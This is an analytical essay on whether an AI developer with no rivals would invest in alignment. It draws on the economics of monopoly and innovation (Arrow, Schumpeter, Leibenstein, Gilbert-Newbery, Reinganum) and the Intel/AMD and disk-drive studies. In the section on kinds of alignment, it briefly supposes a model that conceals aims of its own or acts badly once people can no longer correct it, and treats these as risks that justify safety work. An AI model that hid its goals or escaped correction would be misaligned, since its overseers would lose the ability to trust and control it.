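# Monopoly, innovation incentives and managerial slack: would an AI project without rivals invest in alignment?

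## What is the question, and what do its terms mean?

Economists have disagreed since the 1930s over what happens to a firm with no rivals. Some hold that such a firm has the money and security to invest in new technology. Others hold that it has little reason to do so, and that its managers stop trying. The disagreement bears on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). If one AI developer had no rival close enough to catch up, would it use that freedom to make its systems safe, or would it relax?

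People who worry about races between AI developers tend to hope that a developer without rivals would be safer. A developer that fears being overtaken has a reason to skip tests and release early, so one with a secure lead could plausibly take more time over safety. But it could also use that lead to work less hard, and its ability to invest in safety is a poor guide to whether it will. No developer has such a lead in December 2026, so the project in question is hypothetical, and most of the evidence about it has to come from ordinary industries.

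### The owner and the people inside

Whether a company would invest in safety depends on what its owner gains from investing and on how hard its managers and staff work without outside pressure. These are separate questions because owners and employees can want different things. An owner might gain a great deal from safer systems but employ managers who never build them, or staff might work hard on safety research that the owner would rather not fund.

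The argument about the owner's gain draws on two economists. Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that large firms with some shelter from competition produce much of economic progress, because shelter makes long-range investment possible. Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than an inventor in a competitive industry, because the monopolist already earns a profit that the invention would replace.

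The argument about effort draws on two other ideas. In a 1935 survey of monopoly theory, John Hicks suggested that monopolists would often rather spare themselves trouble than pursue the last of the available profit. *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money* (Alchian and Kessel, 1962) quotes the line that made the idea famous, "The best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." In *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, Harvey Leibenstein (1966) argued that firms commonly produce at higher cost than their inputs and technology require, especially where competition is weak. This excess cost is now known as X-inefficiency.

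These two arguments have developed separately because they differ over a basic assumption. The standard theory of the firm treats a company as a single decision-maker that maximises profit. Alchian and Kessel pointed out that, on this assumption, a monopoly should pursue profit as vigorously as a competitive firm, which leaves slack management unexplained. Work on the owner's gain has mostly kept the assumption. Richard Gilbert's (2006) survey of research on competition and innovation, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, sets aside differences in managerial efficiency when comparing what a monopolist and a competitor earn from an old product. Leibenstein attacked the assumption itself. According to Perelman's (2011) summary of the episode in *Retrospectives*, his target was the belief that firms minimise their costs. A proof that the owner would profit from an invention therefore doesn't refute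 Leibenstein, nor would a survey of lazy managers refute Arrow.

Arrow touched on the gap between owners and managers when he discussed insurance. Fire insurance weakens the motive to prevent fires, since the policyholder no longer bears the whole loss. Dividing a company into shares has a similar effect. It spreads the risk among investors, but the managers no longer receive the full reward for good decisions. Bonuses and prestige can narrow the gap, but Arrow doubted that anything could close it. Managerial slack is the remaining difference between the effort managers make and the effort that would serve the owner best.

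In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, Charles Hitch gives an example. Hitch was an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked largely for the US Air Force. He recalled that before the Second World War, aircraft companies that wanted an Army contract built prototypes with their own money and flew them against each other at Dayton, and the losers did not get their money back. By the time Hitch wrote, the Air Force usually chose a winner from drawings. It then depended on that one supplier, under a contract that covered the supplier's costs and added a fee. The supplier might still assign its best team, out of patriotism or concern for its reputation, but it no longer had a competitor to beat, and the Air Force ended up supervising the work far more closely than a customer normally would. The Air Force's position was roughly that of an owner: it wanted good aircraft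 as much as ever, but the people building them were under less pressure. The example doesn't isolate the effect of losing rivals, because the supplier had lost its financial risk at the same time, and Hitch blamed both.

### Monopoly, cost and market power

A monopolist, in the simplest sense, is the only seller of a product. Economists compare monopoly with a hypothetical extreme called perfect competition, in which many firms sell an identical product and buyers care only about price. The economist White explains that every firm in that setting sells at marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit, and that a firm that tried to charge more would have no customers. Such firms have no market power, which William Landes and Richard Posner defined in 1981 as "the ability to set price above marginal cost" (quoted in *The Economic Rationale for Antimonopoly Law and Policy*).

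Suppose that buyers will take 60 units of a product at a price of 40, and one unit fewer for every 1 that the price rises. Each unit costs 40 to make. Competing sellers undercut one another until the price reaches 40, sell 60 units, and earn nothing beyond their costs, which economists define to include an ordinary return on the money invested. A sole seller has no one to undercut it, but it can sell more only by lowering its price. If it sells 30 units at 70, it takes in 2,100. To sell a 31st, it must drop the price of every unit to 69, which brings in 2,139, and the extra 39 does not cover the 40 that the unit costs. So it stops at 30 units, charges 70, and makes a monopoly profit of 30 on each unit, or 900 in all.

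Market power comes in degrees, and most firms have a little of it. Schumpeter observed that, taken literally, "single seller" would cover every grocer whose shop, location and service differ from the next grocer's. An AI developer with several strong competitors may well charge more than its marginal cost, but that doesn't mean it can ignore them.

### Secure and threatened monopolists

For that reason both Schumpeter and Arrow narrowed the word, and they did so in ways that matter to everything built on their arguments.

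Schumpeter reserved "monopolist" for a single seller whose market is closed both to newcomers with the same product and to existing makers of similar ones. Short-lived monopolies of this kind are common. For example, a village grocer on the Ohio has one while a flood cuts the village off. Schumpeter thought that long-run monopolies hardly exist outside industries that the state protects. Most of the big firms whose record Schumpeter defended were not monopolists in this sense. Schumpeter argued that competition from new products and methods "disciplines before it attacks," because even a firm that is alone in its field knows they could ruin it.

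In Arrow's model, monopoly means barriers to entry, and only the monopolist can invent. Arrow considers a firm closer to competition than to monopoly if it leads because of an earlier innovation and newcomers could still challenge it with innovations of their own. Schumpeter made nearly the same distinction but studied this second kind of firm, so the two were to a fair extent describing different firms, though they are usually presented as opponents.

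Two terms distinguish those firms. A secure monopolist is a sole seller that no rival can displace, whatever it does. A threatened monopolist is a sole seller that an entrant could displace by innovating first. The two may have the same customers, the same prices and the same 900 in profit, but if both did nothing for five years, only the secure monopolist would be sure to remain.

An uncontested AI project is a developer whose lead no rival can close in the period that matters. It resembles the secure monopolist, but only for that period, so whether a project is uncontested depends on how long the period lasts. Suppose a developer is two years ahead of everyone else. If the decisions that matter for safety all fall within the next eighteen months, it can pause for a year of testing and still be ahead when the last of them comes. If they are spread over five years, it might lose the lead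 by pausing that long, and it is then a threatened monopolist with a head start. Much of what people loosely call dominance in technology is of this second kind.

"Without rivals" describes a project's lead in developing the technology, so the project need not be a monopolist in the market sense. A government programme might hold such a lead and sell nothing. A company might hold one and still have to limit its prices because many of its customers are content with cheaper, weaker systems from other firms. Whether the lead brings monopoly profit depends on the customers.

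### Inventions, and who gets to use them

Economists sort innovations by what they change. The standard definitions for official statistics come from the OECD's *Concepts and definitions for measuring business innovation* (2018), a chapter of the manual that guides national surveys of innovation. A product innovation is a new or improved good or service that differs significantly from what the firm offered before and that the firm has put on the market. A business process innovation is a comparable change in how the firm operates that it has put into use. Economic models usually use a narrower definition of process innovation, as a change that lowers marginal cost. In AI, a method that halves the computing needed to answer a question would be a process innovation, and a model that can do work its predecessor could not would be a product innovation, though many advances are both.

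Gilbert defines the incentive to innovate as the profit a firm can earn if it invests in research and development, minus the profit it would earn if it did not. Suppose the monopolist with a profit of 900 could use a new process to cut its unit cost from 40 to 30. It would then maximize its profit by selling 35 units at 65, earning 1,225. Its incentive to innovate is the difference of 325, so an owner who cares only about money would pay at most 325 for the research.

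That sum assumes that the inventor can keep the benefit. Without exclusive rights, rivals copy the invention or arrive at it independently, and the inventor's gain shrinks. A patent gives its holder the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a fixed term. The holder can also let others use it for a fee, called a royalty, and so profit from far more production than its own factories could manage. Gilbert notes that patents give only weak protection in many industries, where firms rely on secrecy or on the cost of the other investments an imitator would have to make.

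Arrow explained why knowledge is hard to own. It costs little to copy, using it tends to reveal it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. It is also hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge what information is worth without seeing it, and once they have seen it, they already have it. An uncontested AI project avoids most of these difficulties by definition, even without patents, because its rivals could learn exactly what it has done and still be unable to catch up in time.

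### What an AI project can invest in

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue what its developers intend and to behave acceptably while doing so. The arguments about monopoly depend on who would pay for alignment work, which varies a great deal with the kind of work.

Capability work lets a system do more, or do the same things at lower cost. It is innovation in the ordinary sense, so economic models of innovation apply to it with little adjustment.

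Commercial alignment is work on an AI's behaviour that customers or users pay for. For example, a business that lets an AI agent handle its accounts wants the agent to follow instructions, admit when it does not know something and avoid deleting files. This work is product development by the standard of the OECD definitions, which list reliability, durability and convenience among the features whose improvement can make a product innovation.

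Catastrophe-only alignment is work that mainly lowers the risk of disaster and that customers do not pay for. Examples would be a long investigation into whether a model conceals aims of its own, or a decision to hold back a finished system for a year because nobody can yet tell how it would act if people could no longer correct it. Customers would see no difference in the product, except perhaps that it arrives late. Such work fits the definitions of innovation badly. Under the OECD's definition, an innovation needs some new characteristic that matters to the firm or its users, but an innovation need not benefit society and may even create safety problems. Catastrophe-only alignment could still count as a process innovation, for example as a new testing procedure that a regulator demands, but its value does not show up as higher sales or lower unit costs. The owner's incentive therefore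 depends on how likely a disaster is, how much the work would reduce that likelihood, and how much of the loss would fall on the owner.

The two kinds of alignment can overlap, and the boundary between them can shift. An experiment on why models give false answers might improve next month's product and also help detect deception in a far more powerful system. A frightening accident could lead customers to pay for precautions they had previously ignored. The distinction still matters, because a company could truthfully say it "invests heavily in alignment" while spending its whole alignment budget on keeping customers happy.

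### Two senses of complacency

Critics of an uncontested lead fear complacency, but that term is also ambiguous. It can mean low effort, as when managers put off hard decisions, staff go home early, and projects drift. It can also mean holding beliefs that nobody tests. A safety team might work long hours while mistakenly assuming that its evaluations would expose a dangerous model, with no outside laboratory in a position to show it the error. Measuring only effort would not reveal this second kind of complacency.

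Leibenstein discussed both. He wrote that neither individuals nor firms work as hard as they could, "nor do they search for information as effectively." He added that people ordinarily have a good deal of "intellectual slack", which is harder to observe than an idle machine. He also admitted that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. The International Labour Organization sent productivity experts to factories in developing countries, and they often traced poor output to senior managers who attended to sales and finance and treated running the factory as a minor task. Leibenstein could not say whether those managers were unaware of what they were losing or did not care enough to find out. For an AI project, the difference would affect the remedy. Better pay or a stricter board might cure idleness, but a team working as hard as it can on a false assumption needs someone with the access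 and the motive to disprove that assumption.

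## Why would a secure monopolist gain less from an invention?

In his case against monopoly, which takes up about four pages of the 1962 chapter, Arrow compared the most that two differently placed inventors would pay for the same cost-cutting invention. People often remember his argument as the broader claim that competing firms do more research than monopolies.

### Arrow's comparison

In the first of Arrow's two cases, many firms make an identical product and sell it at cost. An inventor finds a cheaper way to make it and charges the firms a royalty on each unit. In the second case, one firm makes the product, and only that firm can invent. The buyers, the old unit cost and the invention are the same in both.

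In the first case, producers compete with each other, but nobody races the inventor to the discovery. Nobody copies the invention either, because Arrow assumed for this comparison that the inventor could own the knowledge. The inventor also has no existing profit to lose, whereas the monopolist already earns a monopoly profit.

Suppose buyers take Q units when the price is P = 100 − Q, and each unit costs 60 to make. Competing firms charge 60 and sell 40 units. A monopolist maximizes its profit by selling a quantity equal to half the difference between 100 and its unit cost, and its profit is the square of that quantity. With a cost of 60, it sells 20 units at 80 and earns 400. Profits here are totals over the life of the invention, so they can be compared with a one-off research cost.

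Now suppose an invention cuts the unit cost to 50. The inventor would like the competing firms to charge 75, the price a monopolist with that cost would choose. But any of them can go back to the old method and sell at 60, so the royalty can't exceed 10 per unit. The price stays at 60, the firms still sell 40 units, and the inventor collects 400. The monopolist lowers its price from 80 to 75, sells 25 units and earns 625. It was earning 400 before, so it gains only 225.

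This invention is non-drastic, meaning the old technology still limits what the owner of the new one can charge. A drastic innovation removes that limit. If the unit cost falls to 10, the full monopoly price is 55, and nobody using the old method could match it. The inventor sets a royalty of 45, the firms sell 45 units at 55, and the inventor collects 2,025. A monopolist with the same process would charge the same price and earn the same 2,025, but 400 of that replaces its old monopoly profit, so it gains only 1,625. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, credits the economist Jean Tirole with the usual name for this shortfall, the replacement effect.

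The same arithmetic gives the gains from smaller and larger inventions:

| New unit cost | Inventor's gain | Monopolist's gain | Shortfall | Society's potential gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 40 | 20.25 | 19.75 | 40.5 |
| 50 | 400 | 225 | 175 | 450 |
| 30 | 1,200 | 825 | 375 | 1,650 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 400 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 2,025 | 1,625 | 400 | 3,250 |

In this market an invention is drastic only if it brings the cost below 20, a cut of more than two-thirds. The monopolist's shortfall grows until that point and then stays at 400. As a share of the inventor's gain, however, the shortfall is largest for small improvements. The monopolist gains about half as much as the inventor from cutting the cost by 1, but about four-fifths as much from cutting it to 10. Existing profit therefore discourages routine improvements proportionally more than breakthroughs. The replacement effect would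 hardly weaken the incentive of a developer that expected its next system to earn many times what its present one earns.

The last column shows what buyers and producers together would gain if the product then sold at its new cost. Arrow also concluded that even the inventor in the competitive case gains less than this. Research costing 2,500 that cut the unit cost to 10 would be worth doing for society, yet neither the inventor nor the monopolist would pay for it. Arrow inferred that governments, or other bodies that do not base their decisions on profit and loss, would have to finance part of the world's research.

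### Fewer units to improve

For a drastic invention, the profit it replaces fully explains why the monopolist gains less. The non-drastic case is harder to explain because the monopolist also earns more than the inventor once the invention exists, 625 against 400. Its lead shrinks from 400 before the invention to 225 after, but this example doesn't prove that the lead always shrinks. Chen and Schwartz (2010), in *Product Innovation Incentives*, point out that Arrow needed a separate argument about output to settle the matter.

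A lower unit cost is worth more when it applies to more units. In the competitive industry, the inventor earns 10 on each of 40 units, or 400 in all. The monopolist gains only 225. It saves 10 on each of the 20 units it was already making, or 200, and sells five more units. Those five add only 25, an average of 5 each, because it has to cut its price to sell them. Arrow's proof generalizes this example. When the invention is non-drastic, the monopolist always makes fewer units than the competitive industry and gains, on average, less than the full cost saving on each.

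Suppose the invention costs a fixed 300 to develop. That comes to 7.50 a unit over the competitive industry's 40 units, which is less than the saving of 10. It comes to 12 a unit over the monopolist's 25 units, so the project loses money. Clement defines the replacement effect this way in *What spurs innovation?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The term is better kept for the lost profit, but both explanations describe the same gap of 175, so adding them would count it twice.

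The output argument applies only if buyers purchase less when the price rises. Suppose 40 customers each want one unit and will pay up to 80 for it. Competing firms sell them 40 units at 60, which is the unit cost. A monopolist sells the same 40 units at 80 and earns 800. If an invention cuts the unit cost to 50, an inventor who licenses it to the competing firms collects 400 in royalties, and the monopolist's profit also rises by 400, to 1,200. Arrow's gap disappears even though this monopolist started with twice the profit of the one in the main example, so high existing profit does not by itself make an invention less valuable to its owner.

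### Entry and imitation

The assumption that nobody else can enter fits an uncontested AI project as long as its lead lasts. But a monopolist that fears an entrant will get the invention first could also lose its existing profit, so it can have a stronger incentive to invent than the entrant does.

The assumption of perfect exclusive rights is harder to defend. Arrow conceded that a monopolist might keep more of the benefit of its inventions, and considered this the only reason to think monopoly could give the stronger incentive. In the example, the monopolist has no rivals to copy it, so its gain from the non-drastic invention stays at 225. The inventor's 400 falls below that if imitation and evasion cost the inventor more than 44% of the royalties. For the drastic invention, losing a fifth is enough. Gilbert's survey of the theory found more generally that exclusive rights tend to favour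 competitive markets and non-exclusive rights tend to favour monopoly, with important exceptions both ways. If competing AI developers copy one another's methods within months, Arrow's figure of 400 overstates the incentive to invent under competition.

Licensing also matters, because it lets the inventor profit from the whole industry's output. If the inventor can't license and is one of ten equal producers with no room to expand, it saves 10 on each of its four units and gains 40, far less than the monopolist's 225. Shapiro counts this as a point in Schumpeter's favour, since a small firm that can neither grow nor license has little reason to cut its costs. But Shapiro also argues that when imitators take away a successful innovator's profit, the problem is weak protection for the invention, not too much competition. That seems right, but a firm that expects to be imitated still has less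 reason to invest.

### New products

Arrow's proof is about inventions that make an existing product cheaper to produce. But a new product can sell alongside the old one, and a firm that owns both can set their prices together.

Chen and Schwartz studied this with a standard model in which customers differ in taste, like people living at different points along a street with a shop at each end. Suppose there are 100 customers who will each buy one unit. A product that suits a customer perfectly is worth 60 to them, and one at the far end of the street is worth 40. Each unit costs 10 to make. A monopolist with a single product charges 40, so that even the most distant customer buys, and makes a profit of 3,000.

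The monopolist now adds a second, equally good product at the other end. Even customers in the middle are only halfway from either product, so the monopolist can charge 50 for each and still sell to everyone. Its profit rises by 1,000 to 4,000. If competing firms sold the old product at its cost of 10, an innovator offering only the new one would do best by charging 20 and winning 25 customers, for a gain of 250. The monopolist therefore gains four times as much from the invention as the innovator facing competition, which reverses Arrow's ranking.

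Chen and Schwartz separate two effects. The monopolist's new product takes half the customers away from its old one, whose profit drops from 3,000 to 2,000. They call this effect diversion, and it closely resembles the replacement effect. The second effect, coordination, works in the opposite direction. The monopolist keeps the price of the old product up instead of using it to compete with the new one, so the new product earns 2,000 rather than 250. After the loss on the old product, the monopolist gains 1,000. Their benchmark for a less crowded market is an entrant that faces a single seller of the old product. If the two products are equally good, this entrant would also gain 1,000. In their model, the monopolist gains more than such an entrant only if the new product is better than the old.

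The monopolist's new product still leaves customers worse off. Better-matched products save the 100 customers 500 in total, but the price rise costs them 1,000. Their net loss of 500 accounts for half of the monopolist's gain. Chen and Schwartz found that customers always lose from the new product in this version of the model, but can benefit in an extension they also constructed.

The reversal depends on what kind of product is new. Moresi and Schwartz (2023), in *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation*, compared products that all customers rank in the same order of quality. When the new product is better than the old, the monopolist gains exactly as much as an innovator who faces competing sellers of the old one. Greenstein and Ramey first reached this result in 1998. An entrant facing a single seller of the old product gains more than either. The monopolist can come out ahead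 when the new product is an inferior, cheaper version, as a disposable camera is to an ordinary one. It can then raise the price of the better product without losing buyers who have little to spend, because they can buy the cheaper one. In every case they analysed, customers fared worse under monopoly than under the alternatives.

Arrow's result also holds in full if the new product is so good that the old one no longer limits its price, whoever sells the old one. The new product's owner then earns the same from it in either market, but only the monopolist loses profit on the old product. A secure monopolist therefore has its strongest advantage in adding variants to a range, and a much smaller one in producing a successor that everybody prefers. For an AI developer, that would favour a cheap, limited model or one tuned to a particular trade over a model that makes the current flagship obsolete.

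### Disruption during the change

In the models so far, adoption is instantaneous. In practice, new methods often go wrong at first, and output falls while people learn to use them. *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions* (Holmes, Levine and Schmitz 2008) argues that this gives a monopolist a further reason to hold back. A firm loses its margin on each sale it misses during the change, and a monopolist's margin is larger than a competitive firm's.

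Arrow's own gap is zero in the example of the 40 customers who will pay up to 80, so the example shows the effect of disruption alone. Suppose installing the new process means losing 15 sales before the saving of 400 begins. The monopolist was making 20 on each unit, so it loses 300 in profit and gains only 100 overall. Competing firms were selling at cost, so they lose no profit and the inventor can collect the whole 400. Levine told Clement that monopolists are more conservative "because they have more to lose." If an entrant threatens the monopolist, only large enough disruptions have this effect.

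Plenty of evidence shows that such disruptions happen. Clement describes how Boeing tried to have suppliers assemble large sections of the 787 before shipping them. The suppliers fell behind, Boeing told them to send the work unassembled, and it ended up with a heap of parts and a delay to orders for 817 aircraft worth over $100 billion. The three economists also cite General Motors' robots, Denver airport's baggage system and the Japanese steel industry's change of furnaces.

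There is less evidence that disruption explains why monopolists adopt less. The paper grew partly out of Schmitz's research on iron ore, which found that productivity rose only in countries whose producers faced tough international competition. Schmitz and José Galdon-Sanchez traced the improvement to new work rules. American cement makers also changed their work rules and became more productive when foreign competition increased. The theory predicts this, since firms with lower margins lose less profit when production is interrupted. But the same would happen if managers had tolerated bad work rules until imports forced them to act, and the findings as Clement reports them don't show which explanation is right.

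The size of the loss also depends on whether customers wait. A secure monopolist's customers may have nowhere else to go. If they wait, the monopolist loses some months of profit on each sale but still makes the sale. Even so, Schmitz regarded Boeing's postponed sales as a substantial loss. An AI developer that took a profitable system out of service for lengthy safety testing would incur a similar loss.

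### Which inventions a monopolist would still pay for

A secure monopolist still gains something from an invention. In the main example, it would pay up to 225 for the non-drastic invention and up to 1,625 for the drastic one, while the inventor in the competitive industry would pay up to 400 and 2,025. The replacement effect therefore changes the decision only when the research costs between 225 and 400 in the first case, or between 1,625 and 2,025 in the second. If most of the promising projects in a field are cheap relative to what they would earn, a secure monopolist and a competitive industry would undertake nearly the same ones.

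That holds only if the monopolist's managers take up every project that pays, even when installing it is a nuisance.

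## When does a dominant firm innovate more than a newcomer?

Arrow's monopolist can delay innovating because no other firm can enter its market, but few dominant firms are that safe. If a newcomer might make the invention first, the dominant firm has to compare innovating with being overtaken, and it can have more reason to innovate than the newcomer does. Schumpeter described firms in this position in 1942, and other economists modeled their incentives mathematically forty years later.

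### Schumpeter's case for large firms

Schumpeter (1950), in *Creative Destruction*, an extract from the third edition of *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, argued that economists were judging large firms by the wrong kind of competition. They asked whether rivals kept prices close to cost at a given moment, but innovation was the greater danger to an established firm. A neighbourhood shop, for example, had less to fear from a similar shop than from a department store or supermarket. Schumpeter called the upheaval that such newcomers cause creative destruction. It takes decades, so high prices and restricted output at one moment are weak evidence of how an industry will perform.

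Schumpeter saw large profits as a prize that draws investment into risky ventures. He wrote that in the prosperous 1920s about half of American business corporations made losses, no profit, or too little profit to have justified the effort had it been foreseen. A few firms earned far more than they needed, and their success provided "the baits that lure capital on to untried trails." Suppose that one venture in ten succeeds and that each costs 100. Investors who know the odds will want the winner to earn at least 1,000. A rule that limited winners to an ordinary return on their own 100 would leave nothing to cover the nine failures.

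Firms also need time to recover what they spend. Schumpeter argued that long-range investment is risky because conditions change quickly and unpredictably. Patents, secrecy and long contracts reduce the risk. Where a firm can't get them, he thought, high prices or spare capacity might make it safe enough to invest, much as brakes let a car travel faster. He added that a monopolist often has better finances than many small competitors would, and that monopoly can put more of an industry under its ablest managers. Shapiro gives the point about finance much less weight today, because small firms can raise money from venture capitalists.

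Schumpeter expected a firm to use these advantages only if it could not rest on its position. Outside public utilities, he wrote, a single seller can usually keep its position for decades only if it does not behave like a monopolist, and in manufacturing a monopoly is "in general no cushion to sleep on." One of his examples was the American car industry, where the easiest profits were over by about 1916. Many firms entered anyway, but most had gone by 1925, and three companies ended up with more than 80% of sales. These three avoided the most aggressive tactics against one another, but Schumpeter believed new competitors would appear if the three let quality slip or tried to act together as a monopoly.

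Schumpeter acknowledged that some cartels raise prices without improving their methods, that some monopolists become complacent, and even that a cartel system covering the whole economy might block all progress. His argument therefore applies to monopolists whose position is threatened, and it gives little reason to expect much innovation from secure ones. An uncontested AI project could have the profits, money and scale that he praised, but it would lack the threat that, in his account, makes a firm use them.

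Schumpeter also argued that a large firm would not suppress a new method to protect its existing plant. The money spent on old machines is gone whatever the firm does, so an owner who wants profit will adopt any method that promises a larger future income. The firm may well wait, since a new machine is usually one of a series of improvements and nobody wants to scrap a factory every year. This does not refute Arrow's argument, which concerns how much a monopolist would pay to develop a new method and accepts that it would use one it already had.

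### What the threat is worth

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery modeled this threat in 1982. In the main example, buyers take 100 − P units at a price of P, each unit costs 60, and the monopolist earns 400. Suppose a newcomer can enter the market only if it owns the process that cuts the unit cost to 50. If it enters, the two firms sell the same product and each chooses its output while taking the other's as given, which economists call Cournot competition.

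A firm's best output is then half of what remains after subtracting its unit cost and the other firm's output from 100. Both firms are producing their best output only when the newcomer makes 20 units and the incumbent makes 10. The price is 70, so the newcomer earns 20 per unit, or 400 in total, and the incumbent earns 10 per unit, or 100.

If the incumbent gets the process first, it stays alone in the market and earns 625. Otherwise it earns 100, so getting the process first is worth 525 to it. The newcomer would pay at most 400. The incumbent has more at stake because the two firms together would earn 500, which is 125 less than a monopolist with the same process. This stronger incentive is called the efficiency effect. Spending money to get an invention before a rival does is called pre-emption.

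A secure monopolist would pay at most 225 for this invention. Taking the threat away thus removes 300 of the incumbent's 525, or 57% of its incentive. The proportion varies with the size of the invention:

| New unit cost | Secure monopolist's gain | Threatened monopolist's gain | Newcomer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 20 | 251 | 196 |
| 50 | 225 | 525 | 400 |
| 30 | 825 | 1,214 | 1,111 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
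| 10 | 1,625 | 2,025 | 2,025 |

The threat of a newcomer adds to the incumbent's incentive whatever part of its old profit of 400 it would lose if the newcomer succeeded. This loss makes up more than nine-tenths of the incentive for the smallest improvement, but only a fifth for an invention that cuts the cost to 10. The efficiency effect also disappears once an invention is drastic, because the loser leaves the market and only one seller remains whoever wins.

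The gap between 525 and 400 can make up for the incumbent being worse at research. In *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly"*, Stephen Salant (1982) described their thesis as one about a monopolist that outspends rivals who are more efficient at research. If the newcomer is willing to spend its full 400 to speed up the invention, and the incumbent needs 20% more money to finish by the same date, the incumbent must spend 480. It pays this because 480 is still less than 525.

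Some of this spending benefits nobody else. Suppose a second process also costs 60 per unit, so it is no better than the first. A newcomer with a patent on it could enter, and each firm would then earn about 178. The incumbent would lose about 222, which is more than the newcomer would earn, so it would outbid the newcomer for a patent it had no reason to use. Schumpeter warned that firms often leave patents unused because the process is not good enough, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a patent was unused for that reason or had been bought to block entry. When the threat of entry disappears, customers may therefore lose nothing from part of the cut in research spending.

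The calculation also assumes that the firms can't trade the invention afterwards. The process is worth 125 more to the two firms combined if the incumbent owns it, so both could gain from a sale. If they split the 125 equally, each values inventing it first at 462.50. The incumbent no longer has the stronger motive, and the better researcher is more likely to win, though the monopoly survives either way. Shapiro notes that large firms often do acquire innovative start-ups.

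Gilbert points out that a firm can pre-empt rivals, shutting them out of research, only if its head start also gives it a distinct advantage in securing exclusive rights. Otherwise, several firms can pursue the same invention at once, each with a reasonable hope of profit. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a 1983 paper by Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, models a race between a leader and a follower. Even if the follower's chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's, it drops out unless it can at some point jump ahead, which leaves the leader with nobody to pre-empt. An AI developer with quite a short lead could therefore become uncontested if its rivals saw no way to overtake it.

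### When nobody knows who will succeed

Gilbert and Newbery assumed that research delivers a known result on a known date. Jennifer Reinganum dropped that assumption in 1983, in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*. In Reinganum's model, spending more raises a firm's chance of making the discovery soon but doesn't guarantee it. If the invention is drastic, the incumbent invests less than the newcomer.

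A simplified example shows why. Suppose each firm can run one research programme with a 50% chance of producing the process that cuts the unit cost to 10. If both succeed, a coin toss decides who gets the patent. The newcomer has a 25% chance of being the only one to succeed and a 12.5% chance of winning the coin toss. Either way it gains 2,025, so its programme has an expected value of about 759.

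The incumbent has the same chances of getting the patent. When it wins a toss, it also gains the full 2,025, because it would have lost the market if it had lost the toss. But when it alone succeeds, it gains only 1,625, because it would have kept its old profit of 400 without the invention. Its programme is therefore worth about 659, which is 100 less than the newcomer's.

The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about the incumbent's existing profit. In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the newcomer is certain to get the invention if the incumbent does not. The incumbent will lose its old position either way, so the replacement effect does not affect its decision. In Reinganum's model, both firms may fail for years, and the incumbent keeps collecting its monopoly profit until one succeeds. It therefore has less reason than the newcomer to hurry, and if the invention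 is drastic, there is no efficiency effect to offset this.

For a non-drastic invention, the two effects work in opposite directions. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) reports Reinganum's finding that the pre-emption motive is strongest in this case. With the process that cuts the cost to 50, and again an even chance of success for each programme, the incumbent's programme is worth about 122 and the newcomer's 150. The incumbent's is worth more only if each programme's chance of success is above about 74%. Gilbert and Newbery's conclusion therefore holds better as success becomes more certain.

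Uncertainty also weakens the conclusion about removing the threat. Without the newcomer, the value of the incumbent's programme for the non-drastic invention would fall slightly, from about 122 to 113. The value of its programme for the drastic invention would rise from 659 to about 813, because no rival could take the patent first. The 57% drop therefore depends on a rival being certain to succeed. Research on a new kind of AI system looks closer to Reinganum's case, because the date of success is uncertain and the prize is very large.

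### Intel without AMD

*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) estimates how personal-computer processors would have developed if Intel had never had its main rival, AMD. The two companies sold 95% of these chips, and the data cover 1993 to 2004. Goettler and Gordon built a structural model in which the firms set prices and research budgets every quarter while customers decide whether to upgrade or wait. They chose its parameters so that simulated prices, market shares and rates of improvement matched the real ones, then ran it again without AMD. Nobody has observed Intel without AMD, so the estimate's reliability depends on how accurately the model represents the market.

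Without AMD, processors would have improved 4.2% faster. Research spending would have roughly doubled, from $830 million a quarter for the two firms together to $1,672 million for Intel alone, so the extra money would have bought little extra progress. Prices would have risen by 50%, leaving customers about $12 billion a year worse off despite the better chips. Both research budgets are far below the $6,672 million that a planner would have spent to maximize the total benefit to customers and firms.

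Intel is a secure monopolist in this simulation because no other firm can enter the market, yet it innovates slightly more than the pair did. This is because processors don't wear out, so Intel has to compete with its own past sales. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases were replacements. A customer with a three-year-old chip will buy another only if the new one is clearly better, so a monopolist that stops innovating soon runs short of buyers. Without a rival, it can also charge more for each upgrade.

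The result depends on the market. If first-time buyers had arrived fast enough, Intel would have innovated less as a monopolist, because it could have relied on sales to new customers instead of upgrades. Innovation was also higher with two firms when customers cared a great deal about quality and little about price, although Goettler and Gordon's estimates for processors were far from that combination. Customers who pay for an AI system by the month don't own an old copy that still works, so its seller wouldn't need to innovate to persuade them to upgrade. That doesn't settle how a monopolist would compare with competing firms, because when Goettler and Gordon made chips lose quality over time in their model, innovation fell under monopoly but fell even faster with two firms.

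Another of Goettler and Gordon's simulations comes closer to the case of an AI developer with a long lead. In the real industry, Intel and AMD licensed each other's technology, which helped whichever was behind to catch up. The simulation started with two identical firms and removed that help. The firms competed hard at first, but once one fell far enough behind, it stopped innovating, and the leader then cut its own research. Average innovation was 13% lower than when the laggard could learn from the leader. The laggard stayed on the market and still held down the leader's prices, so the leader faced no threat of being overtaken but gained less from innovating than a monopolist would. An AI developer could end up in the same position if its customers could fall back on cheap, weaker systems and none of the firms selling them could catch up.

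### Old and new hard disk drives

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured the replacement effect and pre-emption separately, which the Intel study does not do. He studied makers of hard disk drives, which went through several generations of ever smaller disks. According to his 2013 working paper of the same title, only about half of the established firms ever moved to a new generation, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

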